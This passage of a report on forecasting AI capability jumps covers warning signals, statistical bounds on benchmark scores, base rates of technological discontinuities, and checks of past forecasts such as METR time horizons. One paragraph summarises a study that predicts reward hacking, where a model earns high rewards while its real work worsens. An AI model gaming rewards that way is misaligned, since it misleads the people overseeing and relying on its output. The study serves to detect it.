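Some internal changes clearly come before an ability. Barez and colleagues describe a model trained to fill in missing words. Its attention heads that follow grammatical structure formed before its scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing these heads delayed the improvement. In another experiment, the mechanism for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge was still barely improving. In both cases, the researchers first identified the mechanism and then looked for it in earlier checkpoints. Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings was found this way.

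A developer could also use a probe, a small program trained to read information from a model's activations. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) finds that a distinction is often present in a model's activations before it appears in the output. In models with 31 million parameters, the delay depended partly on how fast the output layer learned, though that speed had little effect on the final loss. The experiments tested choices between two tokens, which are much simpler than open-ended abilities.

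Such a probe would probably cause many false alarms. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) covers six model sizes at eight checkpoints each and finds that information becomes readable long before it affects the model's behaviour. At most sizes and checkpoints, the information had no effect on behaviour. A probe might therefore detect knowledge relevant to hacking in a model that will never use it.

### The order in which skills appear

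If models learn skills in a regular order, seeing a model learn one skill could warn us that the next is coming. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, call this idea the implicit curriculum hypothesis. They wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 that combine simple ones, such as translating a word and then writing it in capitals. They used these tasks to test checkpoints of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

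Skills appeared in a similar order even in models trained on different data. Copying came first, then simple changes to words, then translation and knowledge of facts, and finally multi-step arithmetic. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.81, which means roughly that two skills picked at random would appear in the same order in both models about four times out of five. The order was much less consistent when Liu and colleagues measured each skill against a model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy.

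In 54 of 76 cases, the combined skill appeared no earlier than either of its components. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in 3 before both. A developer therefore can't safely assume that a model lacks a dangerous skill just because it still fails at one of the components. Having all the components is also weak evidence that a model has the combined skill, since it may have them long before it can combine them.

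Liu and colleagues also predicted each combined task's learning curve without using its own scores, based on how similar the model's internal activations were for that task and others. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. But the activations came from prompts the model had answered correctly, so the model must already have had the skill. Each point on the curve was also estimated from other tasks' scores at that same point in training, so the method fills in a missing curve after the fact and does not forecast future scores.

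A regular order of learning skills could still help someone monitoring a new model, which will probably learn familiar skills in the same order. It is least useful at the frontier, because nobody knows where a skill that no model has learned would fall in the order.

### Signals that need no named skill

A general signal of an approaching jump would be valuable because developers can't name every ability in advance. One candidate is the local learning coefficient, which describes the shape of the loss around a model's current parameters. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε:

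V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the coefficient (the full theory sometimes adds a logarithmic factor). For a model with one parameter w and a loss of w², the acceptable range is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near its minimum and λ is 1/4. A lower value means more nearby settings work almost equally well, which suggests the model has found a simpler solution. Researchers estimate λ by sampling settings close to the current ones.

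In small transformers (the type of network behind most language models), the coefficient changes at about the same points in training as known developments such as the formation of induction heads. Researchers also calculated it for single heads in a two-layer model and discovered a mechanism they had not been looking for, which suggests that the coefficient can detect changes nobody has named. But Barez and colleagues report that researchers matched the changes to known events after training, and that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a jump. The single-head version also takes a lot of computation.

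Ecologists use a different signal, called critical slowing down. *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) explains that a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Measurements of the system therefore vary more, and each one resembles the last more closely. Researchers have looked for these signs before ecosystem collapses, abrupt climate changes and epileptic seizures.

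A simple model is x(next) = a × x + noise, where x is the distance from the system's normal state. If a is 0.5, half of any disturbance disappears in one step. If a rises to 0.9, halving a disturbance takes about 7 steps, and the variance of x is about 4 times what it was at 0.5. At 0.99, halving takes 69 steps, and the variance is about 38 times what it was at 0.5. In principle, someone could use these changes to see the tipping point coming without knowing what will happen there.

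Tests on neural networks have found slowing, but not of a kind that gives a warning. *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks* (2024) measures how long small networks take to learn a set of chorales. The time rises steeply as the networks become narrower, and its inverse falls almost in a straight line towards a critical width. Extending the line could give an estimate of the smallest network that can learn the chorales. However, the line is based on networks that did learn them, so it can't help a forecaster whose models have all failed.

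*Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) looks at text that a partly trained model generates at different settings of temperature, which controls how random its choices are. From around step 100 of training, the long-run statistics of the text began to differ between low and high temperatures. At about the same stage, the statistics began to take longer to settle at temperatures in between, so the slowing gave no advance warning of the change.

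Signs of critical slowing down can also be false alarms. The variance rises if the disturbances become larger, even when the system is no closer to a tipping point. During training, this could happen if the developer raises the learning rate or changes the data. A forecaster would have to compare runs with and without a jump under the same settings, as the grokking researchers did.

Some methods use signals from training to forecast problems before they appear. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn high rewards while the real quality of its work falls. The study's method combined signals such as how far the model had moved from its starting behaviour and how varied its answers were. Given one checkpoint that would lead to reward hacking and one that would not, the method would rank the first as riskier 82% of the time.

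A method this accurate might catch 74% of the cases while wrongly flagging 26% of the others. If reward hacking followed 5% of all checkpoints, it would follow about 13% of the flagged ones. That is a probability gain of 2.6, similar to that of M8, the earthquake prediction program whose alarms lasted months or years.

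## Statistical bounds on what the next models will be able to do

Forecasters can estimate how likely large gains are even without a reliable warning sign. Applying the hazard approach to AI would produce an exceedance curve, which gives the chance of at least one gain of a given size or larger within a set period, or before developers reach a set amount of training compute.

Some researchers have estimated the highest scores that models reach at each level of compute, and others have counted how often technologies have improved in sudden jumps.

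### The highest scores at each level of compute

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates capability boundaries for six tests. A capability boundary here is the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute stay below. The researchers used about 5,000 existing results, mostly from a public leaderboard for models that anyone can download, and tested about 2,400 more models themselves. Developers had trained these models further after pre-training, in many different ways, so models with the same pre-training compute often got very different scores.

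The boundary is an S-shaped curve. If C is pre-training compute, it is:

boundary = y₀ + L ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ C))

The curve starts near y₀ and levels off at y₀ + L, while a and b set where it rises and how steeply. The fit requires b to be zero or positive, so the boundary never falls as compute increases.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to the upper edge of the scores, rather than through the middle as an ordinary fit would, by minimising pinball loss. A model above the curve adds 0.98 to the loss for each point of distance, and a model below it adds only 0.02. Raising the curve slightly therefore reduces the loss from models above it and increases the loss from models below it. The two effects balance when 49 models lie below the curve for every one above, so 98% of models fall below it.

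A curve fitted instead to the best score at each level of compute would partly reflect how many models people had built, because the best of 200 models will usually beat the best of 20 even if training methods have not improved. A single outlier could also distort the curve. One model with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on a set of hard BIG-bench tasks, while the next best model built on the same small Llama model scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they note that such outliers can come from leaked answers or from training aimed at one test.

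To check whether the boundary would have worked as a forecast, they divided the leaderboard's models into four periods ending in March 2025. They fitted the boundary to one period's models and counted how many of the next period's models fell below it.

| Test | Subject | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOPs | In later periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 83% | Rose somewhat at first |
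| BBH | Hard tasks from BIG-bench | 70% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of the MMLU exam | 56% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Difficult competition maths | 54% | Kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 54% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |

On the four stable tests, the share of later models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. But a 2-point shortfall would mean that 4% of models exceed the boundary, twice as many as intended. Averaged over all six tests, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute.

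The check also covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so it supports using the boundary for newer models of a familiar scale, but not for a model trained with ten times as much compute as any before it. Within the familiar range, the boundary mostly stayed above the best scores of the 2,400 additional models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The exceptions were mainly in mathematics.

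The 98% applies to one model picked at random, but policymakers usually care about the best of many new models. If each new model independently had a 2% chance of exceeding the boundary, the chance that at least one exceeded it would be 18% for 10 models, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100. A bound can therefore be reliable for a buyer choosing one model but predict poorly what the best new models will be able to do.

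### When a new training method arrives

A capability boundary depends on the methods developers were using when researchers fitted it. It accounts only for pre-training compute, so better post-training can raise scores without changing the compute figure. The effect was especially large in mathematics. Models that had only been pre-trained were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5, where post-training accounted for much of the final score.

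In a separate analysis based on parameter count, Zhang and colleagues estimated how the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model changed over the whole period. It rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this improvement may come from training models of the same size on more text. Even so, treating the early mathematics boundary as a limit on small models would have been badly wrong.

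Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of training could raise the boundary. More new models than expected would then score above the old curve, and researchers would fit a new one. This is a sensible way to maintain the estimate, but it detects the jump only after the models exist. Compute also doesn't explain every score at the frontier. In a smaller set of leading models, scores on GPQA rose with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a practice version of a US maths competition showed no such pattern.

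A forecaster could allow for new methods by including their probability in the calculation. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a better training method spreads during the next year, and that half of all new models would then exceed the old boundary. The chance that a randomly chosen new model exceeds it is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 16%. That is about eight times the original 2%, and almost all of it comes from the new method. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the chance that a new method spreads, which a forecaster cannot get from the capability boundary.

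### Forecasting rare behaviour after release

The number of opportunities also matters for a single model's behaviour. A developer may test a model on a thousand requests before release, and users may then send it billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast behaviour at the larger scale with extreme value theory, the part of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

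For each test request, they estimated the probability that the model would respond with a particular unwanted behaviour. This probability can be above zero even if the model behaved well every time they tried the request. They then looked at how the highest probabilities grew with the number of requests. If Q(n) is the level that only one request in n exceeds, then for large n:

−ln Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−k)

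The constants c and k come from the ten riskiest requests in the test. For example, suppose one request in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of causing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.16% chance. If the pattern continues, one in 10,000 would have at least a 1.1% chance, and one in 100,000 at least a 4.3% chance. Seismologists use the Gutenberg-Richter relation to extrapolate to rare large earthquakes in much the same way.

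When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the greatest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in requests. In one set of experiments, their method underestimated the greatest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests. An underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

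The forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers did. People who want to misuse a model may change their approach when a request fails, which would make the real risk higher than forecast. The method also applies only to the model tested, so it can't forecast what the next one will do. It can help explain why some behaviours first appear after release. The model may have had the same small tendency all along, and the larger number of requests may have been enough to reveal it.

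### How often other technologies have jumped

To estimate the chance of a jump between models, a forecaster needs a record of earlier jumps. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps in the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, including the speed of messages across the Atlantic, the height of buildings and the power of explosives.

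The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology is at 600 units and has been improving by 2 units a year. If it reaches 800 units five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the jump is 95 years. They counted jumps of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point obviously broke from it.

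| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 88 | 20 (53%) |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 (39%) |
| More than 10 years and robust | 20 | 16 (42%) |
| At least 100 years and robust | 14 | 12 (32%) |

Nuclear weapons increased the energy released per unit of weight by about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. Neither of the two AI trends, the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and accuracy at recognising images, had a jump of even ten years. The image data included the result of AlexNet, a neural network that won a well-known competition in 2012, but covered only the two years before it.

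These percentages are probably much too high for technology in general. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says the investigation began with around ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities, and describes the result as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. It offers a guess that a closer look would confirm a third of these as large and robust, which would be 4 in 50, or 8%, and adds that even this might be too high.

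The criteria are also a poor match for the jumps that AI policymakers worry about. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend in security skills, while the smallest jump that AI Impacts counted was about ten years. A technology could have a seven-month jump every year without appearing in the table. The survey therefore gives some idea of how rare century-sized jumps are, but very little information about jumps of a few months.

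*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) counted much smaller jumps. It used 1.74 million product records to track 204 properties of electronic components, such as the clock speed of memory chips. It recorded an advance whenever the leading products improved by more than about 26% between one year with enough data and the next. This happened in 270 of 2,449 cases, or 11%. In a closer study of 29 properties, 49 of 63 periods of rapid advance lasted only one year.

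M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict the advances. They started with four measures of each property's past progress. Adding twenty indicators describing the products and manufacturers on the market made the forecasts worse. The larger model's forecasts between 20% and 30% averaged 24%, but advances followed only 10.7% of the time.

The average squared error was 0.098 with four indicators and 0.105 with all twenty-four. Forecasting the average rate of 11% every time would have given an error of 0.0975, so neither model beat it. That forecast would have required knowing the average in advance, but the result shows how hard it can be to improve on a simple rate, even with hundreds of past events to learn from.

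### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

A simple average wrongly gives a probability of zero to an event that has never occurred. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) addresses this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost.

Davidson began with the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for cases where we know almost nothing about an event. The rule gives the chance of success on the next trial as:

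(successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

Counting each year since AI research began in 1956 as a trial gives 64 failures by 2020. The rule gives a 1 in 66 chance for the next year and about 20% by the end of 2036. But it would also have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten years, which is far too optimistic for such an ambitious project.

Davidson therefore chose a starting probability of 1 in 300 a year, based partly on how long other ambitious research goals had taken. After n failed years, the chance for the next year is 1 ÷ (300 + n). The chance of failure in every year from 2021 to 2036 is then:

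363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

Counting trials by years gives a 4% chance of success in the next sixteen years. When Davidson counted them by growth in research effort, the central estimate was 8%, and counting by growth in the largest training runs gave 15%. Both quantities were growing quickly, so many more trials would fit into the same period. A weighted combination gave 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

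Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI had come to the goal, so these figures were a starting point for forecasters to update. They also depend heavily on the starting probability, which is largely a matter of judgement. Forecasts of jumps in AI capability can rely less on that judgement because some jumps have already happened.

### The chance of a jump next year

Suppose a forecaster has a four-year record of the best score on some index, including two jumps that each put the score at least six months ahead of trend. She assumes that jumps follow a Poisson process but does not know the rate. Two jumps in four years give an estimated rate of 0.5 a year, and so a 39% chance of at least one jump next year. If the record contained no jumps, the same method would give a rate of zero, implying that a jump is impossible.

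She can avoid this with a Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption for someone who knows very little about the rate. Its effect on the average estimate is the same as adding half a jump to the record. If she has seen k jumps in T years, the chance of at least one in the next t years is:

P = 1 − (T ÷ (T + t))^(k + ½)

With two jumps in four years, the chance of a jump in the next year is 1 − 0.8^2.5, or 43%. With none, it is 1 − 0.8^0.5, or 11%. Four years without a jump are reassuring, but too few to rule one out in the fifth.

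The 43% averages over many possible rates. The 95% interval for the rate runs from about one jump every ten years to 1.6 jumps a year, which means the chance of a jump next year could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The choice of prior also matters when there are few data. If she treated all rates as equally likely beforehand, the chance would be 49% after two jumps and 20% after none.

### How the definition changes the answer

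The same invented record might contain five jumps of at least three months and none of twelve months or more. The forecaster can then calculate three points on an exceedance curve:

| Size of jump | Jumps in four years | Chance of at least one next year |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 months ahead of trend | 5 | 71% |
| At least 6 months | 2 | 43% |
| At least 12 months | 0 | 11% |

She can't use this formula to extend the curve. The record has no jumps of 24 months either, so the formula would give them the same 11% chance as jumps of 12 months, although they must be rarer. She needs a rule that relates the size of a jump to its frequency. If each doubling in size made jumps 2.5 times rarer, as it does between the first two rows, the chances would be 18% for 12 months and 8% for 24. But she has no independent evidence that AI jumps follow such a rule, and five events are too few to establish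 one.

Real data are just as sensitive to the choice of threshold. M'Hamdi and Jeong found 63 periods of rapid advance in the 29 properties they studied when they required an improvement of 26%, but only 18 when they required the leading products to become two and a half times better.

Whether a jump appears can depend on the measure used. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that on three of four measures, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth, which tests unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best. In *TasteVal* (2026), a study of how well AI systems judge which experiments to run, one measure showed a clear change of trend in December 2025, but the change in another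 was not statistically significant.

Forecasters also have to decide whether to count two jumps as one event. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration to April 2024 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and to October 2024 on a measure of how long a task models can complete. Both roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models. A forecaster who counted these as two events in a four-year record would put the chance of another next year at 43%, or at 28% if she counted them as one event with a shared cause.

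The same jump in score also equals fewer months of progress when the trend is steeper. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A score 7 points above expectation is therefore 14 months ahead of the slower trend but only 6 months ahead of the faster one. Unless forecasters fix the unit beforehand, the number of jumps could fall because ordinary progress has become faster.

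### Whether AI progress has a rate at all

These calculations assume that the past rate will continue, but researchers may not keep finding methods as important as reasoning. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models the growth of basic abilities and reasoning separately, with each eventually levelling off. In this model, progress soon reaches a plateau unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives. Epoch AI's index has kept rising steadily, with no such plateau so far. Still, the argument identifies a weakness in rate-based forecasts, because if only one or two breakthroughs matter, there is hardly any data from which to estimate their rate.

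Records also tend to come in bursts. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) examines nine fields, including AI benchmarks, superconductors and Formula 1 racing, and counts the attempts between consecutive records. In every field, most new records came soon after earlier ones, with occasional very long gaps. Among long gaps, doubling the length made a gap only about four to eight times rarer. If records arrived at random at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), a gap of twenty times the average would be about 22,000 times rarer than one of ten times the average.

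If jumps behave like records, a forecast that assumes a constant rate makes the chance of another jump too low just after a jump and too high after a long quiet period. Seismologists had the same problem with aftershocks, so they let the rate change with recent events. AI forecasters could do this too, although many new records are improvements too small to call jumps.

A forecaster using the hazard approach can also let the rate depend on compute, spending or research effort. Suppose compute grew fivefold a year during the four years in which the two jumps in the invented record occurred. That is 2.8 tenfold increases, so she can estimate a rate per tenfold increase and use the same formula. If compute grows fivefold again next year, the chance of a jump is still 43%. If it grows only twofold, the chance falls to 23%, and if it grows tenfold, the chance rises to 53%.

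This is a good answer to the claim that a changing rate makes forecasting impossible, but it works only if we know what the rate depends on. Compute, spending and the number of researchers have grown together, so a short record of jumps would fit a rate that depends on any one of them about equally well. Adding all three to a statistical model would probably not help. M'Hamdi and Jeong had 270 advances to learn from, and their forecasts still got worse when they added more indicators.

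The explanations give different forecasts only when compute and research effort stop growing together. If growth in compute slowed to twofold while research effort kept growing at its old rate, a forecaster who thought compute drove the jumps would say 23%, and one who thought research effort did would say 43%. Averaging the two forecasts would hide why they differ. Publishing both, as Japan's earthquake committee did for the Nankai Trough, would be more informative, and their accuracy could be compared over the following years.

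## How forecasts of frontier AI have compared with what happened

Forecasters have published many numerical predictions about AI since early 2025, and some can now be checked. Almost every central guess is wrong by some amount, so a fairer test is whether the outcome falls within the forecaster's stated range. About eight in ten outcomes should fall inside a forecaster's 80% ranges, and the misses should not all be on the same side. If outcomes repeatedly land above the ranges, the forecaster is probably making a systematic mistake, though any single miss could be bad luck.

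### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed a measure called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert would need for a task that the model should have a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times. Each model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

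P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

P is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a human t hours, and b sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which P is one half. If h is 2 hours and b is 1, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time, on average, on tasks that take a human expert two hours. Models are usually several times faster than people, so they spend much less than two hours on such tasks. Their chance of success also varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

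METR's original study found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about one hour. Over the next twenty months, the slower trend would have raised that horizon to about 7 hours and the faster one to about 32.

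On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Extending the seven-month trend therefore gave a forecast that was too low by a factor of almost four. METR had also published a faster trend based on a shorter, recent record, and a range between the two would have covered the result. Forecasters could have given that range without any warning sign if they had accepted that the recent trend might be right.

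### How fast the horizon was already growing

The choice of starting year strongly affects the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gives these doubling times:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (range 107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is just inside the January range for models since 2023, so it was not much of a surprise to anyone who had used that range.

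Changes to the tests also affect the trend. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and replaced some faulty ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the measured growth between them was faster even though the models hadn't changed.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of the 27-hour horizon reported in November could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

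The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed this range between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and early 2025, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024. It can't explain the later growth from 1 hour to 27 hours, which all happened above that range.

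### A forecast that its author gave up too early

In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she had been far too cautious. METR had just estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The previous leader, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours and had been released only two and a half months earlier. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

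The evidence that Opus 4.6 was a jump over calendar time was weak. With a doubling time of 131 days, a horizon of 5.3 hours should grow to about 8 hours in two and a half months. The model's estimated horizon was 12 hours, roughly two and a half months ahead of that trend. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model could easily have been on trend or below it.

The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Cotra counted 19 software tasks that would take a human more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had completed 14 of them at least once. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

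By late November the best reported horizon was 27 hours, close to Cotra's January median and far below her revised guess. The comparison is imperfect because the year was not over and METR had changed the tasks. Cotra had also thought that METR might be unable to measure horizons as long as her revised guess. Still, her January range has been more accurate so far than the revision, which relied heavily on one very uncertain measurement.

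### Which forecasters were closest

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd checked a wider set of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concludes that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at forecasting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that the progress they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

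Many of these forecasts come from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel that asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Todd joined the panel in August 2025. The table's "typical forecast" is what Todd says most forecasters expected, except for revenue, where it is the superforecasters' figure.

| Question | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
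| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Well below Todd's | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours (range about 5–9) | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | Range included the result | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate, end of 2026 | $90 billion | A higher figure | $100 billion by July 2026 |

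All five results beat the typical forecast. Faster progress in AI raises all of them together, so the table is closer to one large surprise than to five. If the results were independent and each had a 50% chance of beating the forecast, all five would do so only about 3% of the time. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by this point.

Todd also scored his own ranges. He counted three of his five formal forecasts as within range, but this count is provisional because two of the three concern the end of 2026. The other two forecasts, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were far too low. If these were 90% ranges and the outcomes were independent, two or more misses out of five would happen about 8% of the time, but with 50% ranges, two misses would be normal. Five forecasts are too few to show whether someone is well calibrated, although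 two large misses in the same direction are a bad sign.

He explains the misses by saying that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so he often chose a number halfway between the two. The midpoint was a reasonable central guess but a poor description of his uncertainty. If there is a 50% chance of 7 hours and a 50% chance of 32, a forecast of "about 15 hours" with a narrow range will be wrong either way.

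*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that many readers considered extreme, did comparatively well. Todd cites its creators' estimate that events had moved 70–90% as quickly as in the scenario. But it underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard maths problems with known answers. Todd expected models to score 32% on it at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best model reached 40% by the end of 2025, and models reached 94% by September 2026.

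Percentages are a poor way to measure how wrong Todd was, because a score can't keep rising by the same amount as it nears 100%. Todd admits he didn't fully appreciate that going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Forecasters can allow for this by using log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 40% has −0.4 and 94% has 2.8.

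Todd's two forecasts imply that the log-odds of the score would rise by about 1.1 a year between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. At that pace, the score would have risen from 40% to only about 60% in the nine months to September 2026. It actually rose to 94%, an increase in log-odds of 3.2, or about 4.2 a year, which is about four times the pace Todd's forecasts imply. His range would have had to be very wide to include 94%.

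It is less clear that FrontierMath scores jumped. If a score's log-odds rise by 1 every three months, the score goes from 2% to 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. It gains 10 percentage points in the first six months and 61 in the next nine, then slows, so steady progress can look like a jump. Scores of 40% and 94% nine months apart fit this pattern well, but they also fit a real jump, and two scores are not enough to tell the difference.

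The test is now close to its limit. A model that solves 94% of the problems can gain at most 6 more points, so forecasters will need harder problems to detect the next jump in mathematical ability.

Todd blames his misses on how he read the trend and does not name any warning sign he overlooked. He also expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and having new mathematical ideas, and gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major unsolved problem by the end of 2027. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, in September 2026, so Todd now calls his estimate "woefully off". In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for such a result was about 2054.

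If a forecaster gives ten independent events a 7% chance each, at least one should happen about half the time. But this miss is more worrying because it was in the same direction as the others. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did predict the progress in maths in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but so many people make public predictions about AI that one success doesn't show he had a reliable method.

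### Mythos Preview and the difference between a jump and a faster trend

The clearest candidate for a jump over calendar time is Claude Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws. Epoch AI found the practical gain in discovering flaws much less clear. It also estimated a seven-month lead in security skills, but that estimate was very uncertain. If a forecaster had defined a jump as a lead of six months or more, the odds that this one qualified would be only slightly better than even.

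No one seems to have identified a precursor of this particular jump, though there were general signs that progress was speeding up. In February, the UK's AI Security Institute shortened its estimate of the doubling time for security tasks. In March, a month before the announcement, Cotra raised her forecast for software. Both revisions were reasons to expect larger gains soon, but neither was specific to browser attacks or Anthropic's next model.

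Mythos Preview performed well above even the AI Security Institute's revised trend, so a forecast based only on a fitted trend would have missed this result. A forecast that also included, say, a 20% yearly chance of a six-month jump in security skills would have allowed for it.

When a new model scores above trend, a forecaster can't immediately tell whether it marks a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Suppose an index normally rises by 14 points a year, and six months after the last model that was on trend, a new one scores 14 points higher instead of 7. The next models will show which explanation is right:

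| Months since the last model on trend | Old trend | One-off jump, then the old pace | Pace doubled from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +7 | +14 | +14 |
| 12 | +14 | +21 | +28 |
| 18 | +21 | +28 | +42 |

A forecaster looking at the first row can't choose between the last two columns, but she could give each a probability and include both in her range.

By November there was more evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that public models alone can support a case for a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes those models and estimates that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of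 1.3 to 3 times.

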